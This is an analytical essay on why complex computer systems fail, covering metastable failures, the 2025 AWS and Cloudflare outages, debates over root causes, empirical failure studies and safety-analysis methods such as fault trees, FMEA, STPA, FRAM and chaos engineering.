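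The preferred remedy for the retry storm is for the server to answer original requests before copies. In the example, the server would clear the 150 waiting requests in 30 steps and then use its spare capacity to dispose of the copies. Another remedy is exponential backoff, in which the software waits longer before each retry, for instance 4, 8 and then 16 steps.

In this example, backoff works only if the software applies the longer wait to new requests too, because the clients send 30 new requests a step however slow the server is. If the waiting time grows separately for each request, every new request still starts with a wait of four steps. Once the queue exceeds 140, the second copies alone bring the load to 60 a step, and the queue keeps growing.

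Qian and colleagues tested backoff on real software by adding it to four retry loops they had reproduced. It prevented the vicious cycle in three of them. It did not in the Flink case, where the repeated request was sent with a heartbeat that could not be delayed. They also warn that backoff usually has a maximum waiting time, and the cycle can return once the software reaches that maximum.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the account based on overload describes symptoms rather than causes, leads operators to shed load when better scheduling would remove the problem, and misses metastable failures that do not appear as overload. As an example of the last, they describe an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. After several servers crashed, the others had too much to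 do and missed their heartbeats. The manager put them to sleep and woke replacements, but sleep took effect at once and waking took much longer. When the replacements started, too few servers were active, so they too missed their heartbeats. The number of active servers went up and down indefinitely, even after the crashed machines were available again.

The first two criticisms are persuasive for the retry storm, where whether the server recovers depends on the order in which it takes requests. The third is weaker, because the servers at the gaming platform were overloaded. Huang and colleagues' model could describe the incident as a loss of capacity that led to further losses. But it would not have suggested the remedy, which was to delay each sleep command until the replacements were running. If waking takes 60 seconds and the manager waits 10 seconds for a heartbeat, the delay has to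 be more than 70 seconds.

For the cache, Farahbakhsh and colleagues found a way to remove the fault itself. The web server picks some of its database requests at random and never gives up on them, so some answers always reach the cache and it gradually refills.

The method has so far worked on small models. The model of the gaming platform had about 250 lines of code, written in a language the researchers designed for the purpose. Real systems have far more code, and a feedback loop can run through something the model omits. In one incident the researchers cite, the air conditioning failed and a processor overheated. A thermal manager put the machine to sleep to cool it, but the software that distributes work treated the machine as idle and assigned it more work, so it stayed hot. To find this loop in advance, designers would have had to model temperature as a link between the two programs.

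### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage in AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted many services for more than 14 hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), engineers repaired the direct effects of a timing bug in under three hours, but a series of other failures followed. The times below are Pacific time.

| Period | What was wrong | What ended it |
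|---|---|---|
| 11:48 PM to 2:25 AM | Other programs could not find the address of the DynamoDB database service | Engineers restored the address by hand |
| 2:25 to 5:28 AM | The program that manages EC2's physical servers could not catch up with its work | Engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of its machines |
| 6:21 to 10:36 AM | New virtual machines had to wait for their network settings | Engineers reduced the load until the backlog cleared |
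| 5:30 AM to 2:09 PM | Some load balancers, which share traffic among servers, lost connections | Engineers switched off automatic removal of capacity at 9:36 AM, and EC2 recovered |

The bug was in the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One program regularly created a new plan of addresses. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, applied the plans independently so that the work would continue if one failed. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in use.

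That night one Enactor was unusually slow, and between its check and its update to DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan. The slow Enactor overwrote this with its old plan. The second Enactor was deleting outdated plans at the time, and it deleted the old plan along with all the addresses in it. This left the entry empty, and the automation could not repair it. Each Enactor had worked as programmed, and the redundancy meant to protect the service made the collision possible. This interaction was unplanned but not metastable, since no feedback loop kept it going.

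The metastable failure began when DynamoDB recovered. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, manages its physical servers with a program called DropletWorkflow Manager. The program holds a lease on each server and must renew it by checking the server every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the first part of the outage. Virtual machines already running continued normally, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

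At 2:25 AM the manager tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that its attempts timed out before finishing. It then queued new attempts, which added to the work. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". In the terms of Huang and colleagues, the trigger was a load spike and the loop added more load. The manager had evidently been in the vulnerable state beforehand, able to renew leases a few at a time but not all at once.

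AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several fixes, then began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines at 4:14 AM, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM the manager had a lease on every server. The collapse continued for about three hours after engineers restored DynamoDB's address, longer than the DynamoDB failure itself.

Part of the remaining delay was an ordinary backlog rather than a metastable failure. Network settings had piled up while EC2 could not start machines, and the backlog cleared once engineers reduced the load. The load balancers came closer to a self-sustaining loop. Their health checks began sending traffic to new machines before the network settings had arrived, so the same machine could fail one check and pass the next. These alternating results put more load on the health-check system, which slowed down and caused other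 software to take working capacity out of service. AWS's account does not establish whether this would have continued by itself.

AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could correct the timing bug. It also planned to test how the lease manager recovers, limit incoming work based on queue length, and limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Fixing the timing bug would prevent a repeat of that night's trigger, but without the other changes, any failure that kept DynamoDB unavailable for as long could bring down the lease manager again.

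## Whether serious failures have a root cause

The timing bug in AWS's software set off the October 2025 outage, but it does not explain why another program collapsed after DynamoDB had recovered. Whether the bug was the root cause depends on what the term means, which is usually the single cause to which investigators trace a failure. Premise 3, that most serious failures come from combinations, combines two claims. The conceptual claim is that when a failure needed several causes, nothing makes one of them the root. The claim about frequency is that most serious failures needed several. An engineer could accept either claim and reject the other.

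### Four conditions and one outage

A cause is necessary if the failure would not have happened without it. It is sufficient if it would have produced the failure even when everything else was normal. A contributing cause helped cause the failure, or made it longer or worse, but was not sufficient. Many contributing causes are also necessary.

In the earlier example, an online shop's program leaves a database connection open after every refund. The database allows 100 connections. A restart every night closes the ones left open, and the shop handles about ten refunds a day, so the fault has never mattered. Then a product recall brings 300 refunds in one morning. The shop has no alarm for a low number of free connections, and the staff learn of the problem when customers can no longer place orders.

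This outage needed four conditions: the missing line of code, the limit of 100, the recall and the absence of an alarm. If the program had closed its connections, the recall would have done no harm. A limit of 500 would have left room for all 300 refunds. Without the recall, the program would have left about ten connections open by nightfall. With an alarm, the staff could have restarted the program in time.

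Each condition was therefore necessary and none was sufficient. If a condition's share of the outage is the portion that would have been avoided without it, each of the four has a share of 100%, and the shares add up to 400%. Choosing one as the root cause requires some other criterion. An investigator could choose the recall because it was the only unusual event that morning, or the missing line because it is the only one of the four that a programmer would call a mistake.

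### What the term is good for

One defense of the term "root cause" is that it has a practical use, which is to identify what to change first. Suppose that adding the missing line takes half a day and would prevent two outages over the next ten years. Adding an alarm takes five days and would prevent ten outages, including those two, because it would also catch leaks elsewhere in the program. The line prevents more outages per day of work, but the alarm prevents more in total. Both are good reasons for choosing a repair, but they identify different root causes, and neither shows that one condition did more than the others to cause the outage.

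Looking for a root cause also leads engineers to investigate more than the symptom. A restart would have reopened the shop within minutes, but nobody would have found the missing line without investigating further. Sometimes a single fault is enough to cause a failure, as when a program crashes on every order.

People who prefer to list contributing causes also have to choose which ones to include. The outage also required that the shop had customers and that its servers had electricity, but nobody wants those on the list. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which describes a tool that investigates incidents automatically, shortens such lists by leaving out anything that another factor fully explains. That rule would drop the exhausted connections, which were a consequence, but keep all four conditions.

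Critics of the term "root cause", Cook most bluntly, argue that naming one cause can end the search too early. If the shop only adds the missing line, the next leak will go unnoticed too. The term also blurs the difference between what caused a failure and what ended it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents it examined at Microsoft, but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes. Engineers with little time often preferred quicker fixes, such as reverting to an earlier version.

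### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for many websites, failed to deliver most of its core traffic for about three hours. Cloudflare published a detailed report the same day and called the outage its worst since 2019 (Cloudflare, 2025).

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on ClickHouse, a database system that splits a large table across several machines. Users query one combined table, which reads from underlying tables in a second database. They already had access to the underlying tables, and the change also made these tables appear when users asked the system what tables and columns existed.

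One program used this information to build a "feature file" for the software that detects bots (automated visitors). A feature is a trait of a request that a machine-learning model uses to predict whether a bot sent it. The program looked up columns by table name without specifying the database, so its results now included the underlying table's columns as well, and the file filled up with duplicates.

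Because bot operators change their tactics quickly, the program made a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network. The software on those machines reserved memory for at most 200 features, far more than the 60 or so in use, but the new file had more than 200. (Cloudflare says the file doubled, which would give only about 120 features, and does not explain the difference in its report.) The software detected that the file was too long and signalled an error, but it had no code to handle that error, so it crashed and visitors saw an error page.

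| Step | Fault or correct behaviour | If it had been otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The database shows users the underlying tables | Correct, since they already had access to them | The file would have kept its normal length |
| The query does not name a database | Latent fault, harmless until the permissions changed | The file would have kept its normal length |
| Every machine receives the file within minutes | Intended, but the lack of an adequate check on the file was a fault | A check could have rejected the file |
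| The software accepts at most 200 features | Correct, since the limit protects memory | The software might have loaded the duplicates |
| The program does not handle the error | Fault | The program could have kept using the previous file |

Avižienis and colleagues' definition allows that calling something a fault is a judgement, and some of these judgements are open to dispute. The query had returned the right columns until that morning, so an engineer could argue that the permission change broke it.

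The last row also needs a qualification, because preventing the crash alone might have replaced a large failure with a smaller one. Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its software, and only the new version crashed. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked large numbers of genuine visitors.

Cloudflare writes that the permission change triggered the outage, but its list of planned improvements includes neither that change nor the query. The company planned to check its own configuration files as strictly as data from users, add switches for turning features off across the network, and review how its software handles errors. These measures would also help against a bad file with a different origin. If the root cause is whatever most needs changing, the permission change was not the root cause.

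Other conditions lengthened the outage without causing it. Because engineers were updating the database gradually, the program produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it queried, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down as well. Both facts made the engineers suspect an attack. They deployed a correct file at 14:30, almost three hours after an automated test first detected the problem.

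### Catastrophes that simple tests could have prevented

A test that loaded a file with 201 features would probably have revealed the crash. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) found that simple tests could also have revealed the bugs behind most of the worst failures they studied. They randomly sampled 198 severe, user-reported failures in five open-source systems that store or process data on many machines. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost their data.

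In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly.

| How the software handled the error | Share of the 48 failures |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error or only recorded it | 25% |
| It shut down the whole cluster in response to too broad a class of errors | 8% |
| The programmer had left the code unfinished, with a note such as "TODO" | 2% |
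| The code was wrong in a way that any test running it would have exposed | 23% |
| The code failed in a situation the developers had not foreseen | 34% |
| The error handling was not at fault | 8% |

The first four rows add up to 58%, the share that Yuan and colleagues think simple tests or careful reviews would have caught. In one such case, the storage servers of the file system HDFS were supposed to shut down if their software version did not match the coordinator's. The code shut them down on any kind of error, so a brief glitch in the coordinator brought down every storage server.

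A failure in the fifth row was much harder to anticipate. A client with defective memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. Without checking, the coordinator marked the good copies as corrupt, so every other client lost access to them.

The 92% figure is less surprising than it looks, because designers had built these systems to survive the failure of a component. A catastrophe therefore almost requires recovery to fail. If software handled 999 of every 1,000 errors correctly and mishandled the other, causing a catastrophe each time, every catastrophe would still involve bad error handling. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not capture the errors that software handled correctly.

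The 58% is the more important result, and it does not follow from the design in this way. It is also less certain, because it rests on about 28 of the 48 failures. If the 48 were a random sample of catastrophic failures, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 71%. Almost half of the 48 came from HBase, and only two came from Cassandra, where developers handled errors more carefully. The failures also came from bug databases, so few of them are simple configuration mistakes.

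For all 198 failures, catastrophic or not, Yuan and colleagues counted the smallest number of input events that would reproduce the failure.

| Input events needed | Share of the 198 failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 5% |
| More than 4 | 5% |

Of the failures, 77% needed more than one event, and in 88% of those the order of events mattered. These figures give weaker support for premise 3 than they seem to, because the events were mostly ordinary operations, such as starting a service or writing a file. In one HDFS failure, a user uploaded a block of data and then added to it, and then somebody started a second server. The system had failed to update the block's version number in one list, so it never copied the block to the new server. That failure needed three events, but Yuan and colleagues describe only one fault.

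As with combinations of parts, there are far too many possible sequences of events to test them all. But HDFS had only 2,652 blocks of error-handling code, so Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each block and working out a test that reaches it.

The researchers also wrote a program called Aspirator that searches code for the three simplest mistakes in the table. In nine systems it found 121 new bugs and 379 doubtful practices, along with 115 false alarms. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 problems reported to them. Any bug can look easy to catch after it has caused a disaster, but Aspirator found these without that hindsight. The results do not show how many of the new bugs would have caused a catastrophe.

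Yuan and colleagues define the root cause as the initial fault, such as a broken disk or a wrong setting. But they direct their advice at the second fault, in the error handling, because nobody can eliminate every initial fault in a large data centre. Most of the catastrophes needed both faults, which fits premise 3. Yet in more than half of them, an engineer could have found the second fault by inspecting one piece of code. That counts against premise 4, the claim that inspecting parts one by one predicts little.

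### What hundreds of outage reports contain

Studies of running services cover more kinds of failure, but in less detail. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) covers 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015, using 1,247 news stories and public reports. The reports gave no cause for 355 of the outages. The researchers assigned each of the other 242 to one or more of 13 categories, making 340 assignments in total. Upgrades accounted for 16% of these assignments, network problems and bugs for 15% each, configuration for 10% and heavy load for 9%.

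There were only 98 more category assignments than outages, so at most 98 of the 242 outages, or 40%, can have had more than one category. In a 2014 Microsoft Azure outage, an operator made a mistaken configuration change during an upgrade and exposed a bug, which put the outage in four categories. But the 40% figure is a poor measure of how many outages needed several faults, because categories don't correspond to individual faults. A lightning strike that cuts the power counts under both natural disasters and power, although it is a single chain of events, and two separate bugs in the same outage count only once.

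Gunawi and colleagues also asked why services with so many spare components still fail. They concluded that a spare helps only if the system detects the fault, switches over correctly and has a backup that works, and they found examples of each of these going wrong. Sometimes the backup crashed because it ran the same faulty software, as in the earlier calculation about two servers with a shared fault. In a rarer case, a storage problem and an unrelated severed cable together made two of three copies of some data unreachable. They do not count how many outages followed each pattern.

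More recently, *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) traced 32% of 520 incidents to one person or program performing a single operation, such as deleting a resource. The other 68% involved several actors or complex automated processes. That larger share is not clear evidence that most failures come from a combination of causes, because an automated process can carry one mistake through many steps. The paper adds that a single event might still capture the root cause in these cases.

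### How the method of counting decides the answer

Investigators also differ in how many causes they record for each incident. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. When several factors had contributed to an incident, it recorded only the one mentioned first in the incident's summary. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied 22 incidents in one system built on a language model, and required every investigation to name a trigger, a flaw that spread the problem, and something whose absence hid it.

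| Study | Cases | Causes that investigators could record | Cases with more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 48 catastrophic failures | An initial fault and bad error handling | About 92% |
| Gunawi and colleagues | 242 outages with a known cause | Any of 13 categories | At most 40% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 serious incidents | One | None, by rule |
| *When Errors Become Narratives* | 22 hidden failures | Three | All, by rule |

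Agreement among investigators does not solve this problem. When Ranganathan and colleagues labelled 31 of their incidents a second time, about 90% of the labels matched. This shows the engineers applied the rule consistently, but they would have agreed just as often if every incident had three causes and the summaries always mentioned the same one first.

The number of causes also depends on how far back an investigator goes. An investigator of the Cloudflare outage could stop at the crash, the query, the assumption behind the query, or the way the company reviews old code. If the outage and each of its causes had two necessary causes, someone who went back one step would find two causes, and someone who went back three would find eight at the last step. Investigators tend to stop where they find something they can repair, or where their authority ends.

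Human error makes up only 4% of the causes assigned by Gunawi and colleagues, who used the category only when a report explicitly mentioned a person's mistake. Gupta (2025), in *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, cites an estimate of 85% for data-centre outages. Part of the gap must come from the different kinds of outage, since a data centre can fail because of its power supply or cooling. But an investigator who goes back one more step can also turn many technical causes into human ones, because people write the bugs and choose the wrong settings.

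The available reports are not a fair sample either. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019) says that service providers commonly disclose little or nothing about their outages and sometimes do not admit to them. These gaps can make combinations of faults look more common than they are, because public reports leave out single faults that the defences stop but include faults that combine with a second flaw.

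Researchers then filter the reports again. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is a public collection of incident reports from five cloud systems that excludes every report without a stated root cause or remedy. It also leaves out three companies because most of their reports gave too little detail. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) collected 150 incidents in systems with several AI components and accepted only those with a documented root-cause analysis. Such collections are useful for studying known causes, but they cannot show how often investigators fail to find one, because the researchers excluded those cases.

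Hindsight affects even the reports that remain. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected that an attacker was overwhelming the network. This explanation fit the repeated recoveries, the failure of the status page and a recent series of large attacks elsewhere, but it was wrong. They could test it because the errors were continuing, so they could see whether replacing the file ended them. An investigator writing a report weeks later, when the system is healthy again, often has no such test and may settle on the first explanation that fits.

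Despite these problems, the counts support a limited form of premise 3. Many serious failures need a second fault that lets the first one spread, including most of the catastrophes that Yuan and colleagues examined. But even for the metastable failures described earlier, only about 45% of the reports listed more than one trigger, and no study here reliably estimates what share of serious failures in general need a second fault.

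The counts give less reason for pessimism about prevention than premise 4 suggests. If a failure needs four conditions, engineers can prevent it by removing any one of them, even if they don't foresee the whole combination. For example, Cloudflare's engineers could have made their software handle an oversized file without knowing that a change in database permissions would produce one.

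## Methods for analysing failures that have no single cause

Premise 4 is that analysis has to address the interactions between parts, because inspecting the parts one by one predicts little. Engineers have been developing methods for analysing failures since at least the early 1960s. A small example shows how far the different methods can address these interactions.

A company runs its website on identical servers, each able to handle 100 requests a second. To avoid paying for idle machines, it lets an AI agent (a language model that can take actions as well as write text) change the number of active servers in the website's configuration. Every 15 minutes the agent reads the load from a monitoring system and proposes enough servers to handle 25% more than that. A checking program rejects any number that is too low for the reported load, and an engineer approves the rest.

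### Fault trees and failure mode analysis

Fault tree analysis works backwards from an outcome that engineers want to prevent. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes how analysts identify events that could cause the outcome, join them with "and" or "or", and break each event down until they reach basic ones. They then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that are enough to cause the outcome.

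In the example, the outcome to prevent is a website with too few servers. Suppose the agent proposes too few in one review in 100, the checking program misses one such mistake in ten, and so does the engineer. The tree joins these three events with "and". If they are independent, the probability is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one review in 10,000.

But the agent, the program and the engineer all rely on the same monitoring system. If it reports a load that is far too low in one review in 1,000, the agent proposes too few servers and neither check catches the error. Adding this event to the tree with an "or" raises the probability to about 0.0011, 11 times the first figure. The monitoring fault is a cut set by itself because it defeats both checks. A fault tree can represent a shared cause, but only if the analyst thinks of it, and a tree that omits one looks just as complete.

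Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts instead. Analysts list the ways each part can fail, score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. On the usual scales of 1 to 10, a monitoring system that reports too low a load might score 8 × 2 × 9 = 144. A crash of the agent might score 3 × 5 × 1 = 15, because the servers would keep running and the engineer would notice at once. FMEA normally considers one failure at a time and assumes everything else is working. The list is complete only if the analysts know every way each part can fail, which is more realistic for a valve than for a program.

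Khlaaf points out that FMEA is meant to be part of an assessment of how the whole system behaves. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, add that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities together and then ignore the result. Some of those probabilities are manufacturers' claims, which hold only if someone maintains the part properly.

Neither method gives analysts much reason to look for accidents in which no part fails. Suppose 20 servers are running, and the monitoring system is designed to report the average load over the past 15 minutes. The load was 1,000 requests a second for ten minutes and has been 1,600 for the last five, so the average is 1,200. The agent proposes cutting the number of servers to 15, enough for 1,500 requests a second. The checking program accepts the proposal, the engineer approves it, and the website is overloaded. An FMEA has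 no row for this case because every part worked as designed.

### Accidents as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in the early 2000s to analyse such cases. It treats an accident as the result of inadequate control rather than as a chain of broken parts. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) lists four things that any controller, whether a person or a program, needs: a goal, a way to affect the process it controls, a model of that process, and a way to observe the process's state. The agent in the example has all four, but some of what it observes is out of date, so its model of the load is wrong.

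Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns this idea into a four-step procedure. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explains the steps using the definitions in Leveson and Thomas's handbook.

Analysts first identify the losses, meaning harm, damage or costs that the people concerned find unacceptable. In the example, the loss is that customers can't use the website. Analysts then identify the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Having too few servers for the load that might arrive is a hazard even when nobody is visiting the website. Inverting this hazard gives the safety constraint that the website must always have enough servers for that load.

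The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Approves or refuses the agent's changes, pauses the agent | The proposed number and the reported load |
| Checking program | Rejects the agent's changes | The proposed number and the reported load |
| Agent | Adds or removes servers | The reported load |

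Even this small table reveals that all three controllers depend on one source of feedback.

In the third step, analysts look for unsafe control actions. These fall into four types, so analysts ask the same four questions about every action in the control structure.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take an action that is needed | The load is rising and the agent does not add servers |
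| The controller takes an action that creates a hazard | The agent removes servers that the current load needs |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent removes old servers before their replacements have started |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps removing servers after the load has begun to rise |

At this stage, Mylius explains, analysts do not ask why an action would happen or whether a safeguard already exists. They take up the causes in the last step, when they write loss scenarios. Falzone and Treynor Sloss look for these in four places, and in the example each could leave the website with too few servers:

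- The controller behaves wrongly. The agent mistakes requests per second for requests per minute.
- The feedback is wrong or missing. The 15-minute average hides a recent rise.
- An action does not arrive. The agent orders the removal of five servers and the start of five new ones, but the second order gets lost.
- The controlled process behaves wrongly. The agent orders the removal of one server, and the software that carries out its orders removes one in every data centre.

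Each scenario leads to a safety requirement. To address the second scenario, the company could require the agent to use the highest load in the past five minutes. That load was 1,600 requests a second, so the agent would have kept all 20 servers.

Analysts using STPA ask four questions about each control action, so the number of questions grows much more slowly than the number of possible interactions. A system with 50 control actions needs 200 questions, whereas 50 parts form 1,225 pairs and far more groups of three or more. Because analysts examine control actions one at a time, STPA is closer to inspecting parts than premise 4 suggests, although they judge each action by its effect on the whole system. They can still miss an accident that needs several actions in combination if they leave the other actions out of the context.

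Google's experience shows that the method tends to help engineers examine feedback. Google limits the computing resources that each internal service can use, and a program lowers this quota when a service consistently uses less. Lowering a quota below what the service needs is an obvious unsafe control action. Engineers had concentrated on calculating new quotas correctly and understood less about the complicated usage figures that served as feedback for the calculation. According to Falzone and Treynor Sloss, analysts have found in system after system that engineers often understand the feedback less well than the control actions.

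In 2021 a Google program used incorrect usage figures to calculate a quota for a critical service, and the quota was far below what the service was using. The program waited several weeks before applying the new quota so that somebody could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone. When the quota fell, it caused a significant outage. The failure of Google's user-identity system, described earlier, was very similar. The hazardous state had lasted for weeks, so Google had far longer to prevent the outage than if a part had suddenly broken. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not say whether engineers analysed the quota program before or after the outage, so the case illustrates the method but does not test it.

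### Investigating accidents and ordinary work

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) applies the same ideas after an accident. Investigators draw the control structure, then ask why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time and why the controls did not prevent the loss. Mylius lists CAST investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. If a company has already done an STPA, investigators can start from the control structure in that analysis.

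After the overload in the example, an investigator looking for a root cause might stop at the 15-minute average. A CAST investigator would also ask why both checks used the same figures as the agent, whether the engineer could have known that the load had just risen, and who had decided that a proposal to remove a quarter of the servers needed no further review. The answers might lead to a second source of load data, which would also protect the website from other monitoring faults. CAST investigators still have to decide how far back to go, because they can extend a control structure upwards to managers, regulators and lawmakers.

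The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, starts from ordinary work instead of unsafe actions. It describes a system as a set of functions, such as "report the load" or "start a server". For each function, analysts record six things: its input, its output, what must be true before it can begin, the resources it uses, what controls it, and its timing. They then ask how much each function normally varies and how variation in one affects the others. Hollnagel claims that variation in several functions can combine to produce an accident, even if each function stays within its usual range.

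Suppose a newsletter brings extra visitors to the website, which can absorb the rise for 30 minutes before it needs more servers. The rise takes 5 to 15 minutes to show clearly in the average, the engineer takes 1 to 10 minutes to approve adding servers, and the new servers take 2 to 10 minutes to start. If any two of these delays are at their longest and the third is at its shortest, the total is at most 27 minutes and the new servers are ready in time. If all three are at their longest, the total is 35 minutes and the website is overloaded. The delays only add up, but the effect is abrupt because the overload starts once the total passes 30 minutes.

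A FRAM model of this kind shows that the three delays can combine, but not how often they will. If each delay is independently at its longest one time in ten, all three will be at their longest together one time in 1,000. But the delays are unlikely to be independent, because on a busy day the engineer has less time and many other companies are also starting servers.

### Whether finding more hazards prevents accidents

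Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA in an experiment. In the winter of 2014 and 2015, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used the three methods to derive safety requirements for the software in train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students found the methods about equally easy to understand and use. They identified more distinct requirements with STPA, but it took them longer.

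The result supports the claim that STPA makes people consider more possibilities, but it doesn't show that the extra requirements were important. The measure also favours STPA, because an analyst who asks four questions about every control action will generate many requirements almost automatically. The students were beginners, and experienced analysts might be faster with STPA or find more with a fault tree. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the aerospace industry's recommended process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the recommended process had missed, especially in software and human factors, but the comparison came from the method's inventor.

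Finding more hazards is useful only if they include the ones that would have caused accidents and somebody deals with those. If three scenarios account for 90% of a system's future accidents, a fault tree that identifies five scenarios, including those three, is more useful than an STPA that identifies 40 others. A long list can even do harm if engineers have time for only ten repairs and choose the wrong ones.

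Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that Google's engineers have used STPA to find hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems, spending a few engineer-weeks on each analysis. Engineers then made changes to prevent these scenarios, so nobody can tell how many would have led to an outage. Mylius describes an earlier pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google judged in hindsight that finding the same defects at the start would probably have let it prevent at least four major incidents, a worthwhile result for less than one engineer-year of work.

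A better test would randomly assign similar services to STPA or to the company's usual method and then count outages. If services average one outage a year and STPA prevents a fifth of them, researchers would need roughly 350 services in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Google might be able to run that experiment. But Leveson designed STPA for rarer accidents, and if each system has one accident a century, the same test would need about 35,000 systems in each group, which nobody could arrange. Weak validation is therefore partly unavoidable, and fault trees and FMEA are weakly validated too.

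Another objection is that the results depend on the analyst. If the person who draws the control structure leaves out the monitoring system, none of the later questions will be about it. A company can estimate how much its analysts miss by having two teams work separately. If one team finds 30 scenarios, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, then the first team found three-quarters of the second team's scenarios. If it also found about three-quarters of all scenarios, there are about 40, and the two teams together have found 36. If only six were on both lists, the estimate would be 120, and the teams would have missed 72. This calculation also assumes that the two teams' findings are independent. Teams with the same training will tend to overlook the same things, so the true number is probably higher.

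### Injecting faults into live systems

Engineers can also test a running system instead of a diagram, using chaos engineering, in which they inject faults into a live system to see whether the service keeps working. Netflix made the idea popular from about 2010 with Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off its servers at random during working hours. Engineers first choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of orders completed per minute, and predict that it will not change during the fault. They then expose a small share of the traffic to the fault, compare it with the rest, and stop the test if customers start to suffer.

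The company in the example could set aside a small group of servers with its own agent and feed that agent falsely low load figures. If the agent removes servers until requests fail, the engineers learn that the website has no safeguard that works independently of the monitoring system. They can run this test without a correct diagram of the system, and it can uncover connections that nobody had documented.

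A successful experiment gives less assurance, because it covers only the conditions that engineers created. In Huang and colleagues' database tests, one extra second of the same fault turned a brief slowdown into a lasting failure, so an engineer who had tried only the shorter fault would have concluded that the database was safe. The outcome also depended on the load, so a system could pass an experiment under light load and still fail from the same fault under heavier load. Farahbakhsh and colleagues' proof is more general, because it rules out metastable failures in any system that has no metastable fault and meets the assumptions of their model.

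These experiments can also cause the outages they are meant to prevent. Twitter's stress test, for example, caused a metastable failure in a core service. Engineers therefore limit how many users an experiment can affect, but some interactions appear only at full scale. AWS's lease manager could renew a few leases at a time, so a test on a small group of servers would probably have shown no problem.

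### Automated root-cause analysis

Meta automates part of the work of diagnosing failures with a platform called DrP (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025). Engineers write their usual steps for investigating a problem as a program, which DrP runs when an alarm goes off. The program for one service can call the programs for the services it depends on. More than 300 teams at Meta use DrP, which runs 50,000 analyses a day. Meta reports that it has reduced the average time to resolve an incident by 20%, and by over 80% for some teams. But because DrP automates investigations that engineers already know how to do, it helps least with interactions that nobody has foreseen.

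More ambitious programs try to identify the cause from measurements alone, many by looking for the measurement that has moved furthest from its normal value. Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, tested how well this works. They distinguished cases where a program leaves the true cause off its list of possible causes from cases where it lists the true cause but ranks it too low. Three of their data sets come from websites built from many small programs, called microservices, and three from physical systems.

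| Data set | Cases | True cause is among the 15 largest deviations | A leading statistical method ranks it first | A language model ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Boutique (microservices) | 125 | 100% | 78% | 88% |
| Sock Shop (microservices) | 125 | 100% | 86% | 87% |
| Train Ticket (microservices) | 125 | 98% | 56% | 65% |
| Water distribution | 14 | 64% | 21% | 33% |
| Water treatment | 36 | 53% | 19% | 21% |
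| Heating and ventilation | 48 | 35% | 0% | 15% |

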